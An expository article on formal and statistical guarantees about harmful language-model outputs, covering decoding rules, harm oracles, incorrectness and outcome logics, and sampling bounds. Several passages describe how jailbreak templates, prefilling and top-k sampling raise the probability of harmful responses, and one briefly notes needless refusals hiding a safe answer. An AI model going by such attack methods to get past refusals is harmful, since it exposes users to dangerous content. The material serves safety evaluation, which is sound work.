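# Formal guarantees about which harmful outputs a language model can and cannot produce

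## What it means to say that a model can or cannot produce an output

A formal guarantee about a language model's outputs is a statement, backed by a proof or a proven numerical bound, about which responses the model can generate for given inputs or how probable those responses are. Interest in such guarantees comes from the limits of ordinary safety testing. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and evaluators test the models by sending harmful requests and counting the harmful answers. The count doesn't show what the same model might generate on another run, under other settings, or for a request that nobody tried.

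"Can" needs a definite meaning before anyone can say what evidence is enough to establish that a model can or cannot produce a harmful output. The word has several possible meanings here because a language model generates text partly at random.

### Responses and their probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of entries or more. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If u(v) is the logit of token v, then

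P(v | context) = exp(u(v)) / Σ exp(u(w)), with the sum over all tokens w in the vocabulary.

Software picks one token on the basis of these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The response is complete when the software picks a special end token or when the text reaches a length limit. Since each step takes the earlier tokens as given, the probability of a complete response y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a prompt x is a product:

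P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Besides saving computing time, the length limit ensures that every run ends in some response, so the probabilities of all responses add up to one. Without a limit, they can add up to less than one, even if the end token has positive probability at every step. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) constructs such a sequence model, in which all finite responses together have a probability of only about 0.702 and the rest belongs to text that never stops.

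All the possible responses to a prompt form a generation tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token with a given probability, and each complete path from the root is one response, whose probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat this tree as a discrete-time Markov chain, a system that moves at random from state to state with known probabilities. Each state is the text so far. This connects language models to probabilistic model checking, an older branch of computer science that studies whether a system can reach a given kind of state, and with what probability. The tree's size makes this difficult. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, point out that even with only ten tokens available at each step, a twenty-token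 response could take 10²⁰ forms.

A guarantee about harmful outputs needs a fixed procedure, called an oracle, that labels each response harmful or harmless. An oracle may be as simple as a search for banned words. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a verification method, allows string matches, static analysers (programs that inspect code without running it), trained classifiers and language models that act as judges, provided that the procedure is deterministic and depends only on the complete response. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also allows human moderators, but requires that once the beginning of a response counts as harmful, every continuation does too. A dangerous recipe followed by an apology therefore remains harmful. *BEAVER* has no such requirement. Any oracle can mislabel responses, and a guarantee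 based on its labels will contain the same errors.

With an oracle fixed, the harm probability of a prompt is a sum over the tree:

H(x) = Σ P(y | x), over all responses y that the oracle labels harmful.

Wadhwa and colleagues report the probability that a response satisfies a safety property, so the harm probability is one minus their figure. The sum runs over token sequences, and several sequences can produce the same text because a word can be written as a single token or as several shorter ones. A sum that includes only the usual tokenization of a banned phrase is therefore slightly too low.

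### A toy model

Real trees are too large to draw, so this example uses a model small enough to work out by hand. It has two prompts, x1 and x2. For x1, the first token is Refuse with probability 0.95 or Comply with probability 0.05. After Refuse, the response stops with probability 0.98 or continues with "but" with probability 0.02, and "but" always leads to a harmful response. After Comply, the model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.6 or a safe one with probability 0.4. So x1 has four possible responses.

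| Response to x1 | Calculation | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, stop | 0.95 × 0.98 | 0.931 | harmless |
| Refuse, "but", harm | 0.95 × 0.02 × 1 | 0.019 | harmful |
| Comply, harm | 0.05 × 0.6 | 0.030 | harmful |
| Comply, safe answer | 0.05 × 0.4 | 0.020 | harmless |

The harm probability of x1 is 0.019 + 0.030 = 0.049, or about one response in twenty. Nearly two fifths of that probability lies on a path that starts with a refusal, so checking only the first token would miss it. Prompt x2 has no harmful response, so its harm probability is zero. The toy example leaves out the thousands of other tokens to which a real model would give some small probability at every step, and this omission matters later.

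### Decoding rules

The figure of 0.049 assumes that the software draws each token with exactly the probability that the model computes. Deployed software often uses a different decoding rule, which is the procedure for picking the next token. The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) define the common decoding rules that involve chance. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number t before the softmax. Values of t below one shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and values above one spread it more evenly. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. They wanted to improve text quality,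 having found that pure sampling from OpenAI's GPT-2 drifted into incoherence. They attributed this to tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together receive too much probability.

Top-k and top-p truncate the distribution. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write both in one form, with an allowed set A of tokens for each context:

P′(v | context) = P(v | context) / Z if v is in A, and 0 otherwise,

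where Z is the total probability of the tokens in A. Temperature alone never brings a probability to zero. Truncation does, and in the toy model this decides whether harm is possible.

| Decoding rule | Harm probability of x1 |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | 0.002 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.049 |
| Temperature 2, no truncation | 0.204 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0 |
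| Top-p, p = 0.97 | 0.030 |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.049 |

Greedy decoding picks Refuse and then stop on every run, so x1 always ends in a refusal. Top-p sampling at p = 0.95 has the same effect. Refuse reaches the 0.95 threshold by itself, so it is the only allowed option, and stop, with probability 0.98, is the only allowed option after it. Comply and "but" therefore have probability zero, and harm is impossible. At p = 0.99, neither Refuse nor stop reaches the threshold by itself, so Comply and "but" are allowed again and the harm probability returns to 0.049, although the model's weights are the same in every row of the table.

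A proof that some output is impossible has to describe the rule that the software actually implements, because small differences between rules can change which outputs are possible. In Holtzman and colleagues' formula, the probabilities of the allowed tokens must total at least p, but in their prose explanation the total must exceed p. In the 0.95 case, a program that followed the prose would allow Comply, and the probability of harm would be 0.030. Ties cause a similar problem for top-k. Holtzman and colleagues call for a set of exactly k tokens, which is ambiguous when two tokens tie for the last place. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) instead gives tied tokens the rank of the last among them, so a tie at the boundary excludes them all.

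Real models show comparable shifts. Lin and colleagues list default settings for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 uses top-p at 0.9 with temperature 0.6, while Google's Gemma 3 combines top-p at 0.95 with top-k at 64 and temperature 1. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, their search found sufficiently probable harmful responses to 24% of 128 harmful prompts under the default rule. With top-k sampling, the share exceeded 90% for every value of k they tried, from 5 to 20. They attribute the gap to top-k admitting k tokens however improbable most of them are. The 24% is a lower bound because the search hit its ten-minute limit on about 70% of the prompts, but the increase under top-k is hard to dispute.

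High temperature mainly changes the opening of a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined prompts that models refuse under greedy decoding and found that 43% of samples at temperature 2 diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched a known refusal phrase, and the others refused in different words. A sample that diverges can still be harmless, just as Comply in the toy model leads to a safe answer four times in ten.

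Models that differ a great deal can therefore all appear harmless under greedy decoding. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, a public test set. Under greedy decoding, none of the four gave a harmful answer. The researchers then expanded part of the generation tree for each request and added up the probability of the branches that a judge model labelled harmful. The total was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. Their stated settings keep at most two tokens per step and stop after eight, so the labels are based on little more than the opening of a response, and 0.211 should not be read as the probability that a complete answer is harmful. The measure has some support as a ranking. Across 540 combinations of request and attack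 template per model, its rank correlation with the share of harmful answers among 100 full samples was between 0.53 and 0.73.

### Why bare possibility says so little

When the software samples without truncation, every token has a positive probability at every step, because softmax uses the exponential function, which is positive for every finite logit. A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive too. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) concludes that a softmax-normalised model gives nonzero probability to every token string, including odd spellings that no ordinary text would contain. Such a model can produce any poison recipe that fits within the length limit, but only in the sense that it can also produce any page of gibberish of that length. Good safety training changes these probabilities without reducing any of them to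 zero.

Computer arithmetic creates a small exception because it rounds extremely small numbers to zero. This rounding is a side effect of number formats and would be a poor basis for a safety claim.

Training also discourages giving any token a probability of exactly zero. Hewitt and colleagues explain that the usual training loss for a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss would be enormous if a token the model had ruled out then appeared, so training favours giving every token at least a little probability. They describe a trained model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one.

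A proof that a model can produce a harmful output may establish only a tiny probability that it will. Nazeri and colleagues asked Microsoft's Phi-4 about the ingredients of an explosive, using a string match on three chemical names as the oracle. At temperature 0.4, with ten tokens available per step, their method found harmful responses and proved that the harm probability was at least 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴. Someone who had drawn a billion responses every second since the beginning of the universe would not expect to have seen an event of that probability. The true harm probability may be much higher, because the bound includes only the responses that the search reached. Still, proving that a harmful response is possible does not by itself give a user or a regulator reason to worry or to relax.

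There are two ways to make precise the claim that a model cannot produce an output. One is to fix a truncated decoding rule, which gives some outputs a probability of zero. But truncation selects tokens by probability rather than harm, so whether it removes harmful outputs depends on how the model distributes probability. Hewitt and colleagues note that GPT-2 large gives the word "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document's opening word "Donald", so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other continuation, sensible or not. It can therefore remove a token with a probability of 4%.

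The other way is to set a threshold and claim that the probability of harm is at least, or at most, that value. The claim must specify whether the threshold applies to each response or to the total probability of all harmful responses. This matters because long responses are individually improbable even when they are typical. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A million harmful responses with a probability of 10⁻⁸ each have a total probability of 1%, although each one is below a threshold of one in a million.

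Lin and colleagues judge single responses against a threshold that adjusts for length. For a response of n tokens, the threshold is τ(n) = ε × Lₙ, where Lₙ is the expected probability of the first n tokens of an ordinary response and ε is a number that the user chooses. Because Lₙ is tiny for long responses, a single long response that just meets the threshold is much rarer than their description of the default, ε = 10⁻⁴, as harm that might appear once in 10,000 generations. The relative threshold is a sensible way to compare responses, but the sum H(x) is the right quantity for estimating how often users will encounter harm.

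### What a precise claim has to fix

A claim that a model can or cannot produce harmful output is precise once it specifies the model and decoding rule, the inputs, the set of outputs that count as harmful, and the strength of the claim. If it omits any of these, two people can agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about the claim. Lin and colleagues define their formal problem using the same elements: a model, a decoding rule, a prompt, a judge and a threshold.

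Published results often assume a model and decoding rule that no service uses. Wadhwa and colleagues use the model's raw probabilities, which correspond to temperature 1 without truncation, and Kapoor and colleagues define harmful reachability from the same probabilities. Such a bound does not carry over to another decoding rule. In the toy model, "the harm probability of x1 is below 5%" is true at temperature 1 but false at temperature 2. Temperature 0 should amount to greedy decoding, yet *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that verdicts of "refused" or "complied" flipped between repeated runs at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. A deterministic process would produce no flips, so something other than token sampling must have varied, perhaps in the serving software or the labelling.

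A claim that a model can or cannot produce an output may cover one prompt, a list of prompts, a probability distribution over prompts or every prompt that fits in the context window. "The toy model can produce harm on some prompt" is true because of x1, and "the toy model cannot produce harm on x2" is also true. The choice of prompts greatly changed the results that Kapoor and colleagues measured. They wrapped each request in each of 18 jailbreak templates, which are standard phrasings meant to get around a refusal, and took the worst result. The harmful mass rose from 0.004 to about 0.91 for both Qwen models and from 0.211 to 0.782 for Mistral. Mistral therefore had more harmful mass than the Qwen models on plain requests but less with the templates.

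Some interfaces also let the user write the first words of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. Without prefilling, greedy decoding never produced the harmful answer, but if an attacker prefills Comply after x1, it does so every time, because the harmful answer is more likely to follow Comply.

The harmful set is whatever the oracle labels harmful. If the oracle labeled every response beginning with Refuse harmless, the harm probability of x1 would be 0.030 instead of 0.049, with no change to the model or the decoding rule.

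A claim that a model can produce an output is stronger if it requires the output's probability to reach a threshold, rather than requiring only that the output be possible. Gross and colleagues express such claims in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about random systems. The formula P≥0.01 [F harm] means that the probability of eventually reaching harm is at least 1%. For x1 at temperature 1, this formula holds, but it fails when the threshold is raised to 0.1. So the model can produce harm on x1, with a probability of at least 1% but less than 10%.

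Once these choices are made, "can" and "cannot" require different kinds of evidence. The path Comply, harm, with its probability of 0.030, is a witness, meaning that it proves harm is possible on x1, whatever the rest of the tree contains. For x2, even a thousand harmless responses do not prove that harm is impossible if one branch remains unexamined. Lin and colleagues note this asymmetry in their own problem, where a positive answer comes with the harmful response itself, but a negative answer is only as reliable as the search behind it. In program analysis terms, proving "can" requires an under-approximation, a description that contains only real behaviour, while proving "cannot" requires an over-approximation, which includes all real behaviour.

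The contrast is slightly weaker when the claim is about whether the harm probability exceeds a threshold. The witness of 0.030 is not enough to show that the harm probability of x1 exceeds 0.04; showing that also requires finding the path through "but". A single harmless response can also help establish an upper bound on the harm probability. The plain refusal has probability 0.931, so the harm probability of x1 cannot exceed 0.069, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

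## Program logic for proving that something can happen

The distinction between under- and over-approximation comes from research on ordinary software. The main tool there is program logic, a set of rules for deriving statements about a whole program from statements about its parts. Each statement is usually a triple of a set of starting states, a program and a set of final states. A language model fits this form if we treat the complete generation loop as the program, the prompt as the starting state and the response as the final state.

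Let post(C)P be the set of final states that program C can reach from the starting states in P, and let M be the toy model at temperature 1. Then post(M){x1} contains the four responses to x1, two of them harmful, and post(M){x2} contains only harmless ones. A response belongs to the set if its probability is above zero; how far above doesn't matter yet.

### Hoare, incorrectness and Lisbon triples

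In 1969 Tony Hoare introduced the triple {P} C {Q}, which holds when

post(C)P ⊆ Q.

Q over-approximates the set of final states that the program can reach from P. It must contain all of them and may contain others. If Q contains no bad state, the program cannot reach one from P.

Peter O'Hearn turned the inclusion round in *Incorrectness Logic*, a paper for the 2020 edition of POPL, a conference on programming languages. His triple [P] C [Q] holds when

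Q ⊆ post(C)P.

Every state in Q must now be reachable from at least one starting state in P, but Q may omit other reachable states. Edsko de Vries and Vasileios Koutavas had defined an equivalent triple in 2011, under the name Reverse Hoare Logic. Their main example was a function that shuffles a list, and they wanted to prove that every ordering is a possible result, rather than to find bugs (Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva, *Outcome Logic*, 2023). Bruni and Gori's lecture slides *Program analysis* (2024), which reproduce pages of O'Hearn's paper, show that post(C)P is the smallest Q for which the Hoare triple holds and the largest Q for which the incorrectness triple holds.

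A Lisbon triple holds when every starting state in P can lead to at least one final state in Q. This is also an under-approximation, but of inputs instead of results, because P lists some of the inputs from which the program can reach Q. Hence it is also called backward under-approximation. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, the name "Lisbon triple" refers to a conversation at POPL 2019 in Lisbon, where Derek Dreyer and Ralf Jung suggested the idea to O'Hearn and Jules Villard. The condition lacked its own proof system for some time, but *A Comparison of Program Logics for In Correctness* (2024), a workshop talk, presents one called Sufficient Incorrectness Logic.

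The three triples give different answers for the toy model with both prompts as the set of inputs.

| Triple | Meaning for x1 and x2 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoare, with "harmless" as the result | Neither prompt can lead to a harmful response | No, but it holds for x2 alone |
| Incorrectness, with the two harmful responses as the result | Each of these two responses is a possible answer to at least one of the prompts | Yes |
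| Lisbon, with "harmful" as the result | Each prompt can lead to some harmful response | No, because of x2, but it holds for x1 alone |

An incorrectness triple is like a testing team's report that lists the harmful responses obtained but not the prompts that led to them. A Lisbon triple means that every prompt in the set can lead to a harmful response. Only a Hoare triple can rule out harm. All three can be trivially true. For example, an incorrectness triple is always true if Q is empty, and a Hoare triple is always true if Q contains every possible response.

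### Why the consequence rule reverses

Every program logic has a rule of consequence, which derives new triples from a proven one by changing P or Q. In Hoare's logic, the rule allows a smaller P and a larger Q. For example, a proof that no prompt in a large set leads to harm also covers any subset of those prompts, and a proof that every response is a short, polite refusal also proves that every response is a refusal.

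In incorrectness logic both changes go the other way. P may grow and Q may shrink. Suppose that [P] C [Q] holds, that P′ contains P and that Q′ is a part of Q. Adding starting states can only add reachable results, so

Q′ ⊆ Q ⊆ post(C)P ⊆ post(C)P′,

and [P′] C [Q′] holds too. On the toy model, a proof that x1 can lead to both harmful responses gives, without further work, a proof that the prompts x1 and x2 together can lead to the harmful answer after Comply. A million further harmless prompts would make no difference.

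Because Q may shrink, an analysis may drop cases. If a program chooses between two branches, the whole program can reach any result that one branch can reach, so an analyst can skip the other branch. An analyst can also run through a loop twice, record the results and ignore longer runs. For M, examining the Comply branch is enough to prove that harm is possible on x1, whereas proving a Hoare triple about x1 requires examining the Refuse branch as well.

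Lisbon triples don't allow cases to be dropped from Q. Their consequence rule has the same direction as Hoare's, since every prompt in P must keep at least one result in Q. If P consists of one prompt that can lead only to harmful response A and another that can lead only to harmful response B, the Lisbon triple holds for "A or B" but fails for A alone. Zilberstein and colleagues report that this was O'Hearn's main reason for preferring his own triple. He wanted a foundation for tools that search very large codebases, which have to discard cases to save memory and time.

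An incorrectness triple can refute a Hoare triple. If the program can reach a state outside Q from P, then {P} C {Q} is false. O'Hearn calls this the principle of denial. A published jailbreak does the same thing informally, since one harmful answer to x1 disproves the claim that x1 and x2 lead only to harmless responses. A failed attempt to prove the Hoare triple would not refute it, because the proof method may have been too weak.

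### Remembering how a result arose

An incorrectness proof may ignore whole paths, but it must keep the details along the path it follows, whereas a Hoare proof may drop details but must cover every path. Bruni and Gori's slides illustrate the need for detail with a small program that sets y to 42 if x is even and otherwise does nothing. Starting from y = 0, the program can reach a state where y = 42. But the incorrectness triple [y = 0] C [y = 42] is false, because "y = 42" also describes states in which x is odd, and the program cannot reach any of those. The triple becomes true once the result includes the condition that x is even.

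Chat transcripts have the same problem. If the final state records both the prompt and the response, then "a harmful response" also includes a harmful response to x2, which M never produces. The incorrectness triple for the toy model then fails, even though the model has not changed. The triple holds again if the result is narrowed to "a harmful response to x1".

Two papers from 2025 try to remove this inconvenience. *On Extending Incorrectness Logic with Backwards Reasoning* (Verbeek, Sefat and colleagues, 2025) lets the result constrain only the variables that matter, which also makes it easier to work back from a bad result to the inputs that produce it. *Partial Incorrectness Logic* (Verscht, Wáng and Kaminski, 2025) relaxes the triple itself by allowing Q to contain states that the program cannot reach from any starting state. It requires only that every state in Q that the program can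 reach is reachable from P. Under this definition, "a harmful response" is an acceptable result for the prompts x1 and x2, even when the transcript includes the prompt.

But a partial incorrectness triple no longer proves that anything bad can happen. The triple for x2 with "a harmful response to x2" as its result holds because no such response exists. To recover O'Hearn's triple, Verscht and colleagues require a separate proof that the states in Q are reachable. They compare this with ordinary correctness proofs, where a programmer often shows first that the program gives the right answer if it stops and then, separately, that it stops. Their paper focuses on deterministic programs whose steps can be reversed, so applying it to a model that samples at random takes extra work.

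The relaxed triple can also trace harmful responses back to a prompt. If the input is x1 alone, the result is "a harmful response", and the transcript includes the prompt, the triple means that every harmful transcript M can produce began with x1. This is equivalent to the Hoare triple for x2, so a statement in the style of incorrectness logic can also rule out harm for a prompt.

### The objections in Outcome Logic

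Zilberstein and colleagues accept O'Hearn's aims but reject his triple. In their view, it combines the idea that a result is reachable with the separate idea that the list of results may be incomplete. They name several things that this combination prevents.

Incorrectness logic cannot prove that a program is unable to reach a good state. An incorrectness triple can express that the shuffling function returns something that isn't an ordering of the list, but not that it never returns one of the orderings, because leaving a result out of Q doesn't mean that the result is unreachable. The toy model also has a good result that it never returns under greedy decoding. It always refuses x1, so a user never sees the safe answer that follows Comply. A developer worried about needless refusals would want to prove this, and would need a Hoare triple to do it.

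Another objection is that the triple poorly describes what triggers a fault. "At least one of the prompts x1 and x2 can lead to harm" is true, but whoever fixes the model needs to know that the prompt is x1, which a Lisbon triple specifies.

Incorrectness logic does not suit random programs, which is the most serious objection to using it for language models. A probabilistic version of the triple has to treat the whole distribution of results as the final state, so the program must be able to produce, at least in part, every distribution that fits Q. Suppose M gives a harmful response to x1 with probability at least 0.03. A distribution in which every response is harmful also fits that description, but M cannot produce it, so the triple that expresses this true statement is false.

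Replacing "at least 0.03" with "exactly 0.049" does not make the triple true. A distribution that puts all 0.049 on the harmful answer after Comply would satisfy Q, but M gives that answer a probability of only 0.030. The triple becomes true only when Q specifies the probability of each harmful response separately. For a real model, that could require an enormous list just to support one number. Zilberstein and colleagues conclude that probabilistic versions of incorrectness logic are not a promising research direction.

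### Outcomes with probabilities

Like Hoare's triple, Outcome Logic starts from the inputs and describes what follows. Its conditions apply to a whole collection of outcomes at once. A collection satisfies "harmful" if it is not empty and every outcome in it is harmful. It satisfies "harmful ⊕ safe" if it can be split into two parts, one satisfying "harmful" and the other "safe". Every collection satisfies ⊤, including the empty one.

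With this notation the outcome triple

⟨x1⟩ M ⟨harmful ⊕ safe⟩

means that M can produce both kinds of response to x1. If "safe" gives way to ⊤, the triple

⟨x1⟩ M ⟨harmful ⊕ ⊤⟩

means that M can produce a harmful response and leaves the rest open. This is a Lisbon triple in new notation. An analyst can still discard branches, but does so by replacing them with ⊤, so the triple records that something is missing.

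For random programs, the condition P[A] = p describes a group of outcomes that all have property A and have total probability p. The condition P[A] ≥ p is shorthand for (P[A] = p) ⊕ ⊤. A rule for sampling splits the current group into one group for each value that the program might draw and multiplies the probabilities. Applied to M, it gives this proof:

1. Before generation, P[the prompt is x1] = 1.
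2. The first token splits this into P[Refuse] = 0.95 ⊕ P[Comply] = 0.05.
3. The next step after Comply gives P[harm after Comply] = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030 and P[safe answer] = 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020.
4. With ⊤ in place of everything except the harmful group, the result is P[harm] ≥ 0.030.

If the analyst also follows the branch through "but", the bound rises to 0.049. The same rules work when the prompt is random. If one user in ten sends x1 and the others send x2, the bound on the probability of harm over all users is 0.1 × 0.049, or 0.0049.

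Zilberstein and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small learning program that estimates an unknown point t between 0 and 1 from random examples, each labeled with the side of t it lies on. Its guess is the largest example on the lower side, and its error is the distance from that guess to t. The error exceeds ε if none of the N examples lands within ε below t, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Suppose the specification requires an error of at most 0.01 with a probability of at least 90%. With 100 examples, the error exceeds 0.01 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the program fails its specification. The probabilistic incorrectness triple for the same program would have to list the probability of every possible guess.

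The reasoning in the last step refutes any claim that a good outcome has a probability of at least p when the bad outcome has a probability greater than 1 − p. For example, the Comply branch alone refutes the claim that M answers x1 harmlessly at least 98% of the time, since 0.030 is more than 0.02. Zilberstein and colleagues prove more broadly that Outcome Logic can disprove any false outcome triple, so the same logic can be used to prove both correctness and incorrectness.

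The case for Outcome Logic is strong on what it can express and weaker on how much work it takes to use. In Outcome Logic, an analyst who wants to ignore one branch of an ordinary condition, such as whether a variable is true, must add that condition to the description of the inputs, whereas incorrectness logic puts it in the result. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that existing bug-finders already push such conditions back to the inputs to produce readable reports, but they leave it to future work to show that tools built on their logic can handle large codebases.

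*Total Outcome Logic* (Li, Zilberstein and Silva, 2024) adds support for programs that may never stop, by treating running forever as another outcome with its own weight. If a loop continues with the same probability p < 1 after each round, the probability that it is still running after n rounds is pⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the loop has zero probability of running forever. If the chance of stopping instead falls quickly enough from one round to the next, the loop has a positive probability of running forever. A language model's length limit rules out this case. The paper also shows that the logic can express all 16 logics in a taxonomy, so a user who wants a different kind of guarantee can change the postcondition and keep the same proof system.

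### How an under-approximation can prove "cannot"

Proving that a model cannot produce an output takes an over-approximation of its responses. A partial list of real responses can still put an upper limit on harm, depending on which responses are on the list.

Let L be a list of responses that M really gives to x1 and that the harm oracle labels harmless. L is an under-approximation of the safe responses. Everything outside L is then an over-approximation of the harmful ones, because it contains every harmful response along with any safe ones that the analyst hasn't found. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to one,

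H(x1) ≤ 1 − P(L).

With only the plain refusal on the list, the limit is 0.069, as before. Adding the safe answer after Comply lowers it to 0.049, which is the exact probability of harm. If the outputs on a list for x2 have a total probability of one, the probability of harm on x2 is zero.

The argument depends on probability. An analyst who knows only which responses are reachable can't infer anything about the others from finding a refusal, because a program can have any number of reachable results. Li and colleagues describe probability as a fixed resource that the branches have to share, so whatever one branch receives is unavailable to the rest. Without probabilities, adding a branch takes nothing away from the others. The upper limit still holds if some runs never stop, because an endless run uses up probability that a harmful response might otherwise have had.

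Listing one harmful response is enough to prove that the model can produce harm, but a list of safe responses has to cover nearly all of the probability to prove that harm is rare. A thousand safe responses, each with a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ like the earlier 200-token example, have a total probability of less than one millionth, so they leave the upper limit on the probability of harm above 99.9999%.

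### What the theory has achieved in ordinary software

The best documented practical test of incorrectness logic is Pulse-X, a program analyser that Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) describe in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*. It checks C and C++ code for memory leaks and for uses of a null pointer, which crash the program. Its predecessor, Infer, which Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft use, tries to prove that bugs are absent. When a proof fails, it uses heuristics to decide whether to report a bug. Pulse-X keeps much of Infer's machinery but derives incorrectness triples, so each reported bug should correspond to a real run of the program.

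Pulse-X analyses each procedure separately and stores the resulting triples as a summary. When it reaches a call to that procedure, it uses the summary instead of analysing the procedure again. It also infers what must be true of the inputs for a given path to occur. A procedure that writes to whatever address it receives will crash if it receives a null pointer, but this is not a bug if no other code passes it one. Le and colleagues therefore distinguish latent errors, which need particular inputs, from manifest errors, which can occur wherever the program calls the procedure. Pulse-X mostly reports manifest errors, though it makes an exception for leaks. Le and colleagues prove that if a procedure in a complete program has a manifest error, then either the program never uses that procedure or a concrete run leads from the program's start to the error.

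A manifest error is close to a Lisbon triple whose precondition P includes every possible input. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that an outcome triple expresses a manifest error exactly, whereas Pulse-X has to run additional checks on its incorrectness triples. The counterpart for a language model would be a harmful response that is possible whatever the prompt. The toy model has no such fault, because x2 is safe.

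Le and colleagues tested Pulse-X on OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypted communication. One version they tested was from 2015, so they could check which reported bugs the developers had since fixed.

| Version and tool | Reports | Fixed or confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.0.1h, Pulse-X | 26 | 19 fixed (73%) |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1h, Infer | 80 | 39 fixed (49%) |
| OpenSSL 3.0.0 beta, Pulse-X | 30 | 15 confirmed and fixed |

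On the old version, a larger share of Pulse-X's reports led to fixes, but Infer found about twice as many bugs that developers went on to fix. The two tools had only eight bugs in common. A tool that under-approximates would be expected to give more reliable reports but miss more bugs. Pulse-X missed one bug because it drops cases once it reaches a limit on their number, and it reached that limit before the faulty call, which came after 20 conditional statements and two loops.

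The result for the newer version is the most convincing, because the bugs were new. The researchers inspected all 30 reports and judged 15 to be real, 5 doubtful and 10 probably false. They submitted the 15 to OpenSSL's maintainers, who eventually accepted them all. One maintainer at first rejected a report, arguing that the procedure in question stops the program before the error can occur. The error trace showed that the code could call a different procedure with the same name, which doesn't stop the program, and the maintainer then agreed that the bug was real.

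Half of the reports were nevertheless doubtful or probably false, even though a theorem rules out false positives in a mathematical model of the code. Le and colleagues attribute the false reports to library procedures whose code was unavailable to Pulse-X, so the tool had to make assumptions about them. Suppressing every report that involved unknown code would have removed these false reports, but also 5 of the 15 real bugs. At Meta, where several of these researchers worked, a related tool with a slightly looser reporting rule found tens of new bugs during code review, and developers fixed more than 80% of what it reported. The evidence covers two types of memory error, and Le and colleagues do not claim that the results apply to other codebases.

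### What programs have and neural networks lack

Pulse-X analyzed the 22,979 procedures in the newer version of OpenSSL in 16 minutes of computing time. It could be this fast because a proof can follow the structure of software. Programmers divide code into procedures, and a short description of a procedure holds wherever the program calls it. For one memory-allocation procedure in OpenSSL, two triples were enough, one stating that it can return a null pointer and the other that it can return a valid one. Conditions in the code also separate the cases, so once an analyst knows that a pointer is null, the rest of the state often doesn't matter for the next step.

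The generation loop of a language model system has the same structure. It is a short program, and the four-step proof about the toy model followed it line by line. But each pass through the loop calls a neural network, whose output depends on all the earlier tokens and, in a large model, on billions of weights. Developers don't write a procedure for refusing, so there is no separate piece of code to describe once and reuse. The figure of 0.6 for harm after Comply applies only to prompt x1. If even one word of the prompt changes, an analyst has to run the network again.

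Proofs about a network's responses therefore grow with the number of branches the analyst examines. Sequencing is also harder. To join a proof about the first half of a response to a proof about the second half, an analyst needs a condition on the text so far that is short enough to state and strong enough to limit what the network does next. In ordinary code, "the pointer is null" is such a condition. For a network, a condition such as "the response has begun with a refusal" is usually too weak, since in the toy model one in fifty responses that begin with a refusal becomes harmful.

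## Sampling responses and prompts

The simplest evidence about a language model comes from running it and counting. An evaluator sends the same prompt n times, labels each response with the harm oracle and counts the harmful ones. This requires no access to the weights, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the generation tree. For a fixed prompt and decoding rule, each response is harmful with the same probability H, so the count X follows a binomial distribution:

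P(X = k) = C(n, k) Hᵏ (1 − H)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n.

For the toy prompt x1, H is 0.049 at temperature 1. An evaluator who samples twenty responses will therefore see no harmful ones with probability 0.951²⁰, or about 0.37.

### From a count to an interval

In 1934 C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published a method for turning such a count into an interval for the unknown probability. The user chooses an error rate α, which is 5% for a 95% interval, and splits it between the two ends. If x of the n responses were harmful, the upper limit U is the probability at which a count of x or lower would occur only α/2 of the time:

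Σ C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2, with the sum over k from 0 to x.

The lower limit L solves the same equation with L in place of U and the sum running from x to n. When x is 0 the lower limit is 0, and when x is n the upper limit is 1.

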